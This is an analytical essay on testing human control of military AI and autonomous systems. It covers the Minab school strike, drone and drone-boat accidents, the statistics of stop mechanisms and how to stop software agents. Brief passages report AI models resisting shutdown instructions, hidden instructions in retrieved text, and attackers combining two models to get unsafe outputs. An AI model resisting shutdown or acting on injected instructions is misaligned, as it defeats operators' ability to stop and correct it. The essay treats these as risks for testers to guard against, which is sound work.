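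The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a congressional body, held a hearing on military AI on 16 September 2026. Its *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, a governance institute and the University of Massachusetts Boston. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses argued human approval may not be enough to keep people in control, and doubted that anyone could intervene in time.

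Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) called in June for the speed and scale of operations to stay "within the cognitive capacities of users". Testers could set that limit by finding the pace at which reviewers begin to fail to catch wrong targets. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) similarly argues that tests of targeting software should include the operational tempo, since people may have to process thousands of outputs and judge them in seconds.

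Much of the debate concerns the American strike on a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war. Two Tomahawk missiles killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The United States has not disputed responsibility. Newswav's *Concerns raised over US military 'using AI' in Iran war* reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, confirmed that AI helped to process targeting data during the war and maintained that humans make the final decisions.

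The role of AI in the school strike is less certain. The most detailed account comes from Bloomberg, which drew on more than two dozen current and former officials, according to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*. People involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry told Bloomberg that outdated intelligence, a hurried process, cuts to civilian-protection staff and excessive reliance on AI had all contributed. Some personnel reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not.

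Palantir denies that its software was at fault and says it is not responsible for the underlying data. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or chose the school by itself. In October, an official quoted in The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* described the Pentagon's investigation as ongoing. The Pentagon still had not published its findings in early December, according to *How Did AI Fail Trump in His War Against Iran?*, the Iranian outlet AhlulBayt News Agency's summary of a Newsweek article. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that the senators who demanded an investigation in September released nothing that independently established the reported failures.

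The claim about time also rests on anonymous officials. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports their view that the order for an overwhelming opening assault shortened the time for finalising targets. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* adds that Maven helped cut work on target lists from hours of staff time to minutes. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Each check could have taken longer than that. If 20 teams had worked in parallel, each would have had almost half an hour per target, and planners may have prepared many of the targets long before.

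It is also unclear whether more time would have saved the school. An analyst had recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, so a reviewer would not have found the warning in the database entry, however long they studied it. However, commercial satellite images from 2018 showed a football pitch and children's play markings. A reviewer who had ten spare minutes and routinely checked recent images might well have noticed them.

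Testers could separate these explanations by planting outdated records among genuine targets and giving reviewers 2, 10 or 30 minutes for each. Half of the reviewers would have a recent image on the same screen, and the others would have to request one. If extra minutes helped only reviewers who had the image, the first remedy would be better information. If reviewers with the image still missed the outdated records when they had two minutes, the pace would be the problem.

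In another reported case from the same war, a late check worked. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* relays a CNN report that an analyst's chatbot had wrongly identified a Chinese vessel's cargo as material for nuclear weapons. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already airborne when officials rechecked the intelligence and found the error. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. If the account is right, the boarding operation was slow enough to allow the check, but someone still had to decide to make it.

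Investigators also need records that show how people used AI. Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, writes that the Pentagon, when pressed, said it could not determine whether AI had been involved in strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024. A force that cannot tell whether AI was involved in a strike cannot work out how long its reviewers had to catch an AI system's mistakes. For a first estimate, it would be enough to log when a reviewer opened each target, what else was on the screen and when the target was approved.

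### Making the window wider

Designers partly determine how much time an operator has. Supporters of human supervision can therefore accept all the evidence about slow and distracted operators and reply that designers should give them more time, or less to do. But Joe Chapa, an ethics researcher who testified at the September hearing, told Newsweek that armed forces buy these systems to speed up decisions, while making sure the results are right requires slowing down.

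The simplest change is a longer default window. In the invented trial, 30 seconds might have been enough for most of the five operators who acted late, which would raise the success rate from 85% to as much as 93%. It would not have helped the four who never acted. The drawback is that a hostile drone flying at 30 metres per second gets 300 metres closer in the extra ten seconds. If the radar can detect and label drones from farther away, the sergeant gets the extra time without the drone coming any closer than before.

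Testers should assign crews at random to the shorter or longer delay and report, for each group, the share of wrong engagements stopped in time and the share of real attacks that got through. They should also run the trial long enough for habits to form, because operators who know they have 30 seconds may finish another task before they look, using up most of the time they gained.

Staged approval divides one decision into two or more. The sergeant might first approve preparing an interceptor, which she can reverse without consequence, and later approve the launch. The second approval is useful only if she learns or checks something in between. To test this, after the first approval the testers could have the reconnaissance unit radio that its drone is returning early, then count how many operators withhold the second. If nearly all of them still approve the launch, the extra stage adds little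 besides a click and some delay.

Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) describes a similar proposal for targets. The House bill, from July, would require human oversight or approval for intentionally lethal uses of AI-enabled weapons, and would have commanders verify AI-generated targets with a source that doesn't use AI. Such a check might have helped at Minab if the second source had been a recent image, but not if it had been the same outdated database. Checking would also take time. If each check takes four minutes, one officer can verify at most 15 targets an hour, so a unit that wanted 20 would have to add a second officer or stop checking properly.

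Giving each operator fewer machines requires more people rather than more time. In the fan-out example, going from four drones to three would cut the operator's utilisation from 80% to 60%, but a unit with 12 drones would need four operators on shift instead of three. Software that groups alerts or handles routine tasks might achieve the same reduction without extra staff. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) examines such ways of reducing the time that machines wait for an operator. However, automation that removes too much of the work may leave the operator as unprepared as the people in Endsley and Kiris's fully automated condition. A trial could give crews two, three, four or five drones, with and without the extra automation, to find the arrangement in which they stop the most faults in time.

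Some engagements will still leave the operator too little time to intervene. If an incoming rocket leaves six seconds and the fastest crews need nine, no staffing plan will let the operator cancel a wrong engagement. The programme should then remove that task from the operator in the function allocation, so that nobody later blames the operator for failing at it. The remaining human decision is whether to turn on automatic mode. Testers can examine that decision by giving commanders a forecast of the night's traffic and asking them to predict what the system will shoot at.

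## Does disengaging or deactivating the system work, and is it safe?

Even if an operator gives the command to disengage or deactivate in time, the system still has to carry it out and end up in a safer state than before. An interceptor that breaks off its attack, for example, will still come down and could hit people or property on the ground.

### Six ways to stop a machine

Designers can give an operator at least six ways to stop a machine. Two of these, powering it off and rendering it harmless, deactivate it. The other four disengage it but leave it switched on.

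| Stop | State of the machine afterwards | When stopping is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Abort one action | On, and free to begin the next action | The target was a real attacker, or an interceptor in flight falls on something |
| Hold fire | On and tracking, but unable to launch | The enemy attacks during the hold |
| Hand control back | On, and following the operator's controls | The operator is busy, or the controls are at the wrong setting |
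| Return or loiter | On, and following a path set beforehand | The path crosses other traffic, or fuel is short |
| Power off | Off, but possibly still moving | The machine is in the air or travelling fast |
| Render harmless | Unable to act even if a command arrives | Someone has to approach the machine to do it, or the unit needs it again soon |

A single button marked "stop" hides these differences. The right choice also changes during a mission, so testers need a list of which stops are available at each moment and what state each one leads to. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 calls such a list a "state transition matrix", which it defines as a description of how a system can move from one operating state to another.

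An aircraft, unlike a vehicle in a depot, has to come down before it can be safely powered off. The US Navy's Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, weighs up to 3,150 pounds, according to AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace*. In March 2012, a Fire Scout returning to the frigate USS Simpson could not lock on to the system that guides it to the deck. Naval Air Systems Command's *Navy investigates unmanned helicopter mishaps* describes how operators made several approaches, then moved it a safe distance from the ship and ditched it in the sea. The Navy later recovered it, according to the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E. In this case, the operators still had a link to the helicopter and open water to bring it down in. Engadget's *MQ-8 Fire Scout UAV resists its human oppressors, joyrides over Washington DC* (2010) reports that the Air Force had to take down one of its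 own MQ-9 Reaper drones in Afghanistan in September 2009.

A shutdown can also go wrong on the ground. In November 2020, testers had a newer Fire Scout idling at an airfield in Maryland and sent it a shutdown command from a maintenance laptop. Military Times' *Another Navy Fire Scout drone suffers mishap* (2020) reports that the rotor tipped far enough to hit the ground and apparently cut the cable to the laptop. That would have disconnected the testers from the aircraft when they needed to know whether it had stopped. The Navy was still investigating the cause when the article was published.

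### A link that came back too soon

Handing control back to a person can itself cause an accident, even though it may seem the safest way to stop the system because it leaves a person in charge. One such accident happened on 22 August 2023, when a crew of two was landing an MQ-9A Reaper by remote control at Kanoya Air Base in Japan. The US Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* gives the sequence of events to the second.

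| Seconds after touchdown | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The wheels touch the runway and the pilot moves the throttle to idle |
| 3 | The ground station loses its uplink, and the aircraft's lost-link software sets full power for another circuit |
| 12 | The aircraft lifts off |
| 18 | The uplink returns, control passes back to the pilot, and the engine follows the pilot's throttle, which is still at idle |
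| 22 | The aircraft stalls |
| 29 | The pilot pushes the throttle forward and pitches the nose up steeply, which makes the stall worse |
| 33 | The aircraft hits the runway |

The lost-link software and the handover each worked as designed, but together they cut power to an aircraft that had been airborne for six seconds. The Air Force lost the $21.5 million aircraft, though nobody was hurt.

Crews knew of this hazard and had two standard defences. They could move the throttle to match the software's setting, or switch off the ground terminal, which gave up control of the aircraft but prevented the link from returning. The pilot had 15 seconds to do either. The pilot also had more than 1,500 flight hours in this type of aircraft and had experienced link problems daily during the deployment.

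The investigating board named two causes: the loss of the uplink, and the crew's failure to carry out and check the go-around procedure. It did not list the automatic handover as a cause or contributing factor, but the aircraft would probably have survived if the software had kept its own throttle setting until the pilot accepted control. Engineers call a handover without a sudden jump in settings a *bumpless transfer*. However, requiring operators to accept control first briefly delays those who need it immediately.

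A simulator test could have measured the risk of relying on the crew. Testers would cut the uplink at each stage of a landing, including just after touchdown, restore it after unpredictable delays, and count how many ordinary crews matched the throttle in time. Equipment checks alone were a poor guide at Kanoya, where technicians had twice replaced a ground terminal antenna and it had passed its operational checks both times.

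### The Fire Scout near Washington

When operators lose contact with an uncrewed system, its lost-link routine is the only remaining way to stop it. On 2 August 2010, operators at the Patuxent River naval air station in Maryland lost contact with a Fire Scout about 75 minutes after takeoff. Its software should have brought it back to base, but according to FlightGlobal (2010), it flew away to the northwest.

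Flying's *Unmanned Navy Copter Goes Rogue in D.C. Airspace* reports that the helicopter travelled about 23 miles at 2,000 feet and entered the outer ring of the restricted airspace around Washington. A Navy spokesman quoted in CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace* said it was about 40 miles from the city. The operator regained control by switching to another ground station, and the aircraft landed safely. No conflicts with manned aircraft were reported.

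The Navy blamed a software anomaly that had let the aircraft depart from its programmed procedures. It restricted Fire Scout flights and modified the software. In the Navy's defence, a test flight exposed the fault before an armed version could fly off in the same way, but the Navy found it by accident, in some of the most sensitive airspace in the country.

The Navy also pointed out that its Fire Scouts had flown more than 1,000 hours since December 2006. Flight hours are the wrong unit for judging a lost-link routine, because the routine runs only when the link fails. If the link had dropped ten times in those hours, the routine would have been tested ten times.

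In a governability test, testers would have cut the link on purpose at several points on the route, first in simulation and then over an empty range. They would also have checked what happens when the return program fails. One safeguard is a separate limit on where the aircraft may fly, which would still work after that failure. Another is the second ground station, which operators used to end the Fire Scout's flight towards Washington. Testers should time how long operators take to switch stations, since the aircraft keeps flying in the meantime.

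Testers should ask the operators where the aircraft will go. Published accounts of the 2010 flight disagree on this. Engadget reports that the Fire Scout was programmed to circle when communications failed, while a Navy commander quoted by AVweb described an immediate return to the airfield. An operator who is wrong about this would look for the aircraft in the wrong place and misinform air traffic controllers.

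A year later, the Navy and the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, disagreed about how much a lost link matters. On a deployment aboard the frigate USS Halyburton, the Fire Scout completed 29 of its 58 assigned missions, according to the testers' report as quoted by UAS Vision. DOT&E listed the data link's reliability among the deficiencies to correct before the Navy fielded the system widely. Admiral Bill Shannon, whose office ran the programme, told Breaking Defense (2011) that the findings reflected problems corrected early in the voyage. He also rejected the idea that losing the link for five minutes made a five-hour mission incomplete.

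Shannon had a good point about the mission, since five minutes is less than 2% of five hours. But for those five minutes, nobody could have stopped the aircraft. Testers can avoid this dispute by reporting mission success and the longest period without control as separate results.

### The drone-boat accidents of 2025

On 23 June 2025, a support boat was towing an unmanned vessel out of a harbour in California when the vessel's engine started. It accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention. In DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, a Navy spokesperson attributes the accident to an "inadvertent command", based on a preliminary investigation, but does not say whether a person or a malfunction caused the command. The Maritime Executive's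 *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) attributes it to a human participant, which goes further than the Navy's statement.

The vessel could still act on an order to start its engine while it was under tow with a person just ahead of it. Where the order came from hardly matters to the captain. The vessel needed to be harmless, and switching it off, if that was done, did not make it so.

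Testers could have found this in the harbour before anyone attached a tow rope. They would put the vessel into its towing state, send every start command that the control station and the autonomy software can produce, and check whether the engine starts. If it does, the fix may be as simple as a breaker or removable key on the vessel itself, under the control of whoever has to go near it.

The second accident happened in July during a Navy test off the California coast. One drone boat stalled. While officials tried to fix a software glitch, another boat struck its side, vaulted over its deck and crashed back into the water. The striking boat appeared to continue on its course, according to The Maritime Executive. Reuters, which obtained the videos, cites a person with direct knowledge who blamed both accidents on a combination of software failures and human error, including breakdowns in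 communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. The Navy and both boatbuilders declined to comment.

A trial of one boat would not have revealed this danger, which arises when a boat stops in the path of others. Testers should make one boat stall without warning in front of others and check whether they detect it, whether they receive its status, and whether a single command can stop the whole group. At 30 knots, a boat covers about 15 metres a second. If the team takes ten seconds to notice the stall and send the command, and a following boat needs another 40 metres to stop, that boat must be at least 190 metres away when the first one stalls.

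A single outage can also cut the link to a whole group of vehicles. In August 2025, a worldwide outage of the Starlink satellite network left two dozen unmanned Navy vessels adrift off California for almost an hour, according to *Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon's Growing Reliance on SpaceX* (2026), a Reuters article published by Marine Link. The article also describes tests in April 2025 in which the network had trouble controlling many vehicles at once. A stop command that reaches one boat in half a second may arrive late when a dozen boats share the connection. The vessels did no reported damage while adrift during the August outage, but drifting could be dangerous in a shipping lane or within range of an enemy.

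### A test matrix for stopping

These accidents happened at different stages of a mission, with different links and numbers of machines. A test of the off switch on one parked machine would have missed nearly all of them. Testers can cover the possibilities more systematically with a matrix of four variables. For the drone-supervision station and its six drones, the matrix might include:

- **Misbehaviour:** a wrong report, a drone that leaves its area, a task that continues after a cancellation, frozen software, or two conflicting commands
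- **Mission phase:** launch, transit, search, or return
- **Link:** good, delayed, jammed, lost, or just restored
- **Number of drones:** one, three, or six

Further entries can come from hazard lists. Fornoff's 2018 presentation on the safety of unmanned systems lists unsafe returns to base, machines in an indeterminate state, and an enemy jamming a machine or taking control of it.

Testers should also disable the uplink and downlink separately. If only the uplink fails, as at Kanoya, the operator may still receive pictures from a drone she cannot command. If only the downlink fails, her command may work without her knowing, and she may send another that makes things worse.

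For each combination, testers record five measures. They take *command received* from the machine's log, because the station's log shows only that it sent the command. *Time to effect* runs from the command until the machine's behaviour changes. *Confirmation* is what the operator saw and whether it was accurate. A light that turns green when the operator presses the button, whatever the drone does, is worse than no light. *Remaining effects* are the consequences that continue after the stop, and *safe recovery* is whether the unit gets the machine back undamaged and ready for use. The table gives illustrative pass criteria for five of the combinations.

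| Combination | Command received | Time to effect | Confirmation | Remaining effects | Safe recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone leaves its area; transit; good link; one drone | Within 1 second | Turns within 3 seconds | "Holding" appears only after the drone reports it | Drone stays clear of the air corridor | Resumes on a new order |
| Drone leaves its area; transit; lost link; one drone | None arrives, so the drone must act alone | Starts its lost-link routine within 30 seconds | Screen shows the last position and expected path | No conflict with other aircraft on that path | Lands at the planned site |
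| Wrong report; search; delayed link; six drones | Station holds the right report | Before the report leaves the station | Screen names the held report | No copy reaches the artillery | Other reports continue |
| Conflicting commands; return; link just restored; one drone | Latest recall arrives, and the drone discards older orders | No jump in speed or height | Screen shows who has control | No old task restarts | Lands normally |
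| Frozen software; return; jammed link; six drones | Each drone logs the recall from a backup radio | All turn for home within 20 seconds | Screen counts the drones that have answered | Operator can locate any that have not | All six land without converging |

Testers need their own way to stop the system during a trial. In its guidebook on autonomous systems, the Department of Defense recommends giving them an interface with features such as emergency stop buttons and interlocks. The unit will not have that interface in service, so if testers have to use it because the operator's stop did not work, they should record a failure, even if the drone lands safely.

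The matrix has 5 × 4 × 5 × 3 = 300 combinations, too many for live trials. Simulation can cover them all, at least for the machine's behavior. A live trial can cover every pair of conditions, such as a jammed link during launch or six drones with frozen software, with 25 well-chosen combinations. Testers can then add the combinations in which the system performed worst in simulation, since some faults appear only when three or four conditions occur together.

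### How many successful stops are enough?

A stop that works every time in a trial could still fail later. The Department of Defense explains in the same guidebook that proving safety is difficult because it means proving that hazards do not exist. As in the trials of operators, testers can only use a run of successes to put an upper limit on the likely failure rate.

Suppose a stop works with probability *R* on each attempt. The chance of *n* successes in a row is *R* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *Rⁿ*. For 95% confidence, testers choose *n* so that a stop with reliability *R* or worse would have at most a 5% chance of passing:

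*Rⁿ* ≤ 0.05, which gives *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(*R*), rounded up

For 90% reliability, this is −2.996 / −0.1054 = 28.4, so testers need 29 trials without a failure. For 99%, it is −2.996 / −0.01005 = 298.1, so they need 299. For 99.9%, they need 2,995. Each additional nine requires about ten times as many trials.

A good system can fail under this rule. A stop that works 99.9% of the time has only a 74% chance of getting through 299 trials without a failure. Testers can instead allow one failure in a longer test, which takes 46 trials for 90% reliability and 473 for 99%. They must choose the rule before they begin, because the stated confidence is wrong if they extend the test only after seeing a failure.

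The formula assumes that every trial has the same chance of success and that the outcome of one does not affect another. Software tests can easily violate these assumptions. Pressing the same button 299 times on a parked drone, with its software in the same state, may provide little more evidence than pressing it once. Trials on machines that share a communications link are not independent either. The Starlink outage cut off two dozen boats through a single network failure, so it should not be counted as 24 independent failures.

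The trials also have to resemble the conditions the system will face in service. Suppose testers record 299 successful stops, 290 over a good link and nine under jamming. The overall result meets the 99% requirement for that mix of conditions. But nine successes are compatible with a success rate as low as 72% under jamming, which may be when the unit needs the stop. Showing 99% reliability separately in all 300 combinations of the matrix would take 89,700 trials. A programme should therefore decide which conditions need their own reliability estimate and concentrate its live trials on those.

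Finally, everyone has to agree on what counts as a failure. If the drone stops but the screen still shows it moving, a tester who considers only the drone's behaviour will record a success. Engineers may also want to discount a failure after fixing its cause. That is reasonable only if they restart the count of successful tests from zero, because the earlier successes came from the old version.

### Stopping a software agent

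Stopping a software agent does not undo what it has already done, so switching it off may not be safe, even though it cannot crash to the ground as an aircraft can. In a hypothetical case, an agent that plans supply convoys at a brigade headquarters reads a false report at 09:00 that a bridge is down. It messages 12 units, changes three fuel orders, asks two other agents to plan new routes, and schedules a further update for 11:00. An officer notices the mistake and stops the agent at 09:04.

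The screen correctly shows that the agent has stopped, but the 12 units have the message and some may already be moving. The fuel orders are in another organisation's computer. The two other agents are still planning routes around a bridge that is intact, and the scheduler will send the update at 11:00.

A test has to continue after the agent is stopped. Testers can give the agent a false report in a simulated headquarters, let it act for a few minutes, stop it, and then watch every connected system for at least a day. They should collect evidence from the systems that received its messages and orders, because the agent's own log may omit actions by the agents it delegated to. The useful measures are the number of new actions after the stop, the time until the last one, and the number of earlier actions that staff find and correct.

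Stopping an agent completely also requires withdrawing its access. An agent usually acts through accounts, keys and temporary passes that other systems accept, and some passes stay valid after the agent stops, until they expire. If the officer ends the process but a pass lasts another hour, a second copy of the agent, or another agent it delegated work to, could keep using that pass. Testers should try each form of access from outside the agent after the stop and record when the last one fails. In experiments, some AI models have not complied with instructions to shut down, so the stop mechanism should work without the agent's cooperation.

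Withdrawing an agent's access at the wrong moment can itself do damage. For example, an agent might change a fuel order by cancelling the old one and then placing a new one. If it loses access between the two steps, a unit gets no fuel. Designers can prevent this by making the receiving system carry out both steps or neither. To check that this works, testers should stop the agent at many points during a task, including halfway through a change.

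Recovery depends on people as much as software, because someone has to list the agent's actions, decide which to reverse, and send corrections that the units will believe. A fuel order may be easy to restore, but a convoy that has left needs a new order, and once an officer has read a secret message, the disclosure can't be reversed. Testers could give the staff the agent's records and measure how long they take to restore the original plan. If the staff restore the fuel orders but miss one of the 12 units, the stop has failed for that unit.

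Staff must also be able to take over the agent's work when it is stopped. An agent that has managed convoys for six months may be the only part of the headquarters with current information about them. Stopping it during a battle could be as risky as switching off an air defence system during an attack, so a trial should include an hour of planning by hand.

### False stops, enemies and suppliers

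A stop that is easy to trigger is also easy to set off by mistake. During the Halyburton deployment, a headset cord pressed a keyboard's space bar and started the Fire Scout's self-destruct countdown, according to the testers' report quoted by UAS Vision. Operators learned from this that the space bar sometimes acted as the enter key. Fox News' *Single Keystroke Nearly Self Destructs Unmanned Navy Copter* explains that the self-destruct procedure required several steps and that the aircraft survived.

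Requiring several steps or signals reduces false stops, but it can also block real ones. Suppose a command channel delivers a real stop command 95% of the time and produces a false one on 1% of missions. The table shows what happens if designers combine several such channels that fail independently.

| Arrangement | Real stops that work | Missions with a false stop |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 95% | 1% |
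| Either of two channels is enough | 99.75% | 2% |
| Both of two channels must agree | 90.25% | 0.01% |
| Any two of three channels must agree | 99.3% | 0.03% |

A two-out-of-three arrangement is better than a single channel on both counts, though it costs more and loses its advantage if one jammer can block all three channels. Designers can also choose a different arrangement for each kind of stop. A mistaken order to hold fire for ten seconds usually does less harm than a mistaken self-destruct command, so designers can make the hold-fire order easier to give, but even ten seconds may be too long under heavy attack.

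Test results should also include false stops, or a machine that stopped at the slightest doubt would pass. The Department of Defense rules out that approach for weapons in Directive 3000.09, explaining that minimising failures "does not mean achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets."

An enemy may try to trigger stops deliberately, as in the denial-of-governance attacks that Sahoo describes. A jammer is enough to stop drones that return home when they lose their link. A programme could let the drones continue for ten minutes before they return, but nobody could stop them in that time. This may be acceptable for an unarmed drone taking pictures inside a fixed area, but much less so for an armed one. Testers can have an opposing force jam the link for different periods and send forged stop commands, then report the missions lost and the time without control.

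Suppliers can also stop a system, by accident or on purpose. The Starlink outage halted the Navy's boats by accident, but Marine Link also cites a Reuters report that Elon Musk unexpectedly switched off Starlink access for Ukrainian troops trying to retake territory. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, quoted in the Marine Link article, thinks the benefits of a cheap, nearly global network outweigh the risk of an outage.

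NSPM-11 is meant to prevent companies from disabling military systems without the government's approval, but satellite networks and data centres can still fail. Testers can find out what would happen by withdrawing each outside service (the satellite link, the cloud computers, the map data and the AI model) in turn, without warning the operators. They would use the same five measures as for any other stop, and also record how long the unit takes to switch to a substitute. If there is no substitute, the official who approves the system should know that before the unit depends on it.

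## Does a test result still hold once the system is in use?

Suppose the airfield's crews pass their trial in March by stopping 90% of wrong engagements in time. By September, the contractor has updated the classifier twice, half of the tested operators have moved to other units, and the enemy has started flying drones in pairs. The approving official still has the 90% figure on file, but its reliability depends on how closely the system in use resembles the one in the trial.

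### What has to match

The software, settings, screen and hardware should be the same in the test as in use. A programme may test a model on a large server and then compress it to fit a computer in a vehicle, which can change some of the labels it assigns. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets procedures for operational tests of AI, requires testers to consider the effects of such conversions. The crew should have the same number of people, with similar training and experience. The mock enemy should know as much about the system as a real opponent would after months of probing it. The test should also include the weather, birds and radio interference expected in use, and everything else the crew has to do.

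A result from mismatched conditions can still be useful if the testers reported each condition separately, because a unit can reweight the figures to fit its own circumstances. For example, suppose crews stop 95% of wrong engagements with six tracks on the screen and 60% with twelve. If 80% of the wrong engagements in the trial came with six tracks, the overall result is 88%. At an airfield where 70% of wrong engagements come with twelve tracks, the same crews would stop only 70.5%. This method covers only conditions that the testers tried, so it can't be used to estimate performance with 20 tracks.

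The measure also has to reflect how well the system works in use. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) recommends that programme offices keep revising their metrics with testers and operators, because technical performance may not correlate directly with operational performance. A classifier that improves from 96% to 98% accuracy could make the airfield less safe if the crews respond by checking fewer labels.

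### Live exercises, simulators and mixtures

Testers distinguish *live* trials, in which real people use real equipment, from *virtual* ones, in which real people use simulators. In *constructive* simulation, the people are simulated too. A mixed trial might show a sergeant two real drones and ten simulated ones on the same screen.

| Setting | What it makes realistic | What it cannot reproduce well |
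|---|---|---|
| Live exercise | Radio links, weather, tiredness, equipment faults | Dangerous failures, large attacks, identical repeats |
| Simulator | Rare errors and heavy workloads, repeated exactly for every crew | Faults and enemy tactics that nobody programmed |
| Mixed trial | Real equipment under a simulated mass attack | A seamless join between real and simulated events |

None of these settings reproduces the fear of a real attack. Trials that mix real and simulated elements have another weakness. If simulated drones fly more smoothly than real ones, or appear on the screen half a second late, crews may learn which tracks are harmless. The Department of Defense wants mixed trials so that testers can explore failures and degraded conditions safely, but it also requires testers to validate how faithfully these trials represent the system and its surroundings.

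Testers can check a simulator by running some scenarios both in the simulator and on the range. If crews stop 90% of wrong engagements in the simulator but only 75% in the same scenarios on the range, something in the simulator is making the job easier. Finding the cause, fixing it and comparing again is safer than subtracting 15 points from every other simulator result, because the gap may be larger at night or under jamming.

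### Why 300 trials may count as 44

A programme can test software on millions of simulated cases but has only tens of people available, so it may give each crew many trials. Repeated trials with the same crew provide less evidence than the same number spread across different crews, because a crew that misses one wrong label is more likely than other crews to miss the next.

Statisticians measure this similarity with the within-crew correlation, *ρ*. At 0, a crew's second trial is as informative as another crew's first. At 1, every later trial repeats the first result. If each of *k* crews does *m* trials, the effective sample size is

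*km* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]

With 10 crews, 30 trials each and a correlation of 0.2, the effective sample size is 300 / (1 + 29 × 0.2) = 300 / 6.8, or about 44. The table shows how it changes with the number of crews at the same correlation.

| Crews | Trials per crew | Total trials | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 300 | 44 |
| 30 | 10 | 300 | 107 |
| 100 | 3 | 300 | 214 |
| 10 | 300 | 3,000 | 49 |

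Running ten times as many trials with the same crews would add only five to the effective sample, which cannot exceed 50 with ten crews. Adding crews is much more useful. The earlier trial of the drone-supervision station had 24 operators facing six faults each, so at this correlation its 144 faults would give an effective sample of 72.

Suppose the ten crews stop 270 of 300 wrong engagements. A tester who treats the trials as independent would report a 95% confidence interval of about 86% to 93%. An effective sample of 44 widens it to roughly 78% to 96%, and having so few crews should widen it a little more. If a programme's developers had promised to stop at least 85% of wrong engagements, they could claim success on the first interval but not on the second.

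A correlation of 0.2 also means that crews differ a great deal. If the average success rate is 90%, individual crews' rates would typically differ from it by about 13 points, so some crews would almost never miss and others would miss a quarter of the time. The official needs to see the weaker crews' results in the report, because one of those crews may be on duty when the friendly drone returns.

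### Eight assumptions that agents weaken

In the tests discussed so far, the machine stayed the same from one trial to the next. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, an August 2026 review by Ulysse Richard and colleagues, examines what happens when the machine changes between trials. The team screened 26 documents on testing, mostly American, British and NATO, and extracted 240 practices. For each practice, they asked what testers must assume about a system for it to work. They found eight assumptions, which they sorted into four groups, and concluded that agentic systems weaken all eight.

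| Group | What testers assume | How an agent weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | They can divide behaviour into classes and sample each one | An agent invents sequences of actions that nobody listed |
| | They can specify the inputs | An agent picks its own sources, and retrieved text may contain hidden instructions |
| | The connected tools and systems are fixed | New tools and agents can join after approval |
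| Stability | Repeated trials are independent samples of one process | Each step affects the next, and memory links one trial to another |
| | Evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | Memory changes behaviour while the software version stays the same |
| | The goal stays fixed | An agent reorders its own priorities |
| Composability | Parts behave together as they did alone | Agents act on one another's unpredictable outputs |
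| Supervisability | An operator understands the system and can stop it in time | The agent's work is opaque, changeable and fast |

In one of the review's examples, an agent proposes moving a maintenance unit between support areas. It also proposes moving the unit that screens the main force, an hour before that force goes into action. Sampling becomes difficult because a tester who groups both proposals under "reassign a unit" might try only the harmless one.

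On composability, Richard and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt. An attacker obtained unsafe outputs less than 3% of the time using either of two AI models alone, but 43% of the time using both together. That rate would not carry over to a military headquarters, because the experiment involved a deliberate attacker, but it shows that testing two models separately for safety can miss what someone can do with both.

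The review's conclusion rests mainly on reasoning from the properties of agents. The review includes no tests of its own, and most of the literature it covers predates the use of agents. It also relies on public documents, so it may have missed better methods in secret programmes. Its argument is still convincing where an agent plainly breaks an assumption, as when it carries memories from one trial into the next.

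The US Department of Defense's manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and expressly leaves out generative AI and reinforcement learning until test procedures mature. The Department of War's *DoW Manuals & Publications*, which has entries up to July 2026, lists no amendment to the manual. If the agents in Agent Network run on language models, the manual's procedures do not cover them.

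### When approval becomes routine

Supervisability is the assumption closest to governability. It holds if the operator has an accurate idea of what the system is doing and will do next, notices trouble, and has the authority and time to prevent harm. Agents make each of these conditions harder to meet because they change over time, delegate work, and reason in ways that are difficult to inspect. Explanations of their reasoning are also often incomplete.

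Richard and colleagues illustrate the danger with a system that continually proposes new tasks for military units. The number of proposals each officer has to check depends on the system's output rather than the number of staff, and officers have the least time to check them when the fighting is heaviest. Approval rates rise both as the system becomes more reliable and as approving becomes a habit, and once officers approve nearly everything, the system is in effect making the decisions.

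The approval rate can't show whether an officer is catching all the wrong proposals, as an example with invented figures illustrates. In January, an officer checks 40 proposals in an eight-hour shift, with 12 minutes for each, and rejects four. By June, the officer has 160 proposals to check, with three minutes for each, and rejects two. The approval rate has risen from 90% to almost 99%, but this could mean that only two of the June proposals were wrong and the officer caught both, or that eight were wrong and the officer approved six of them.

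To find out which, a second officer with plenty of time could recheck 100 of the 158 approved proposals. If six of the 158 were wrong, the sample would almost certainly include at least one of them. Testers should also record why officers reject proposals, as the review recommends, since two rejections for spelling mistakes would show very little about oversight.

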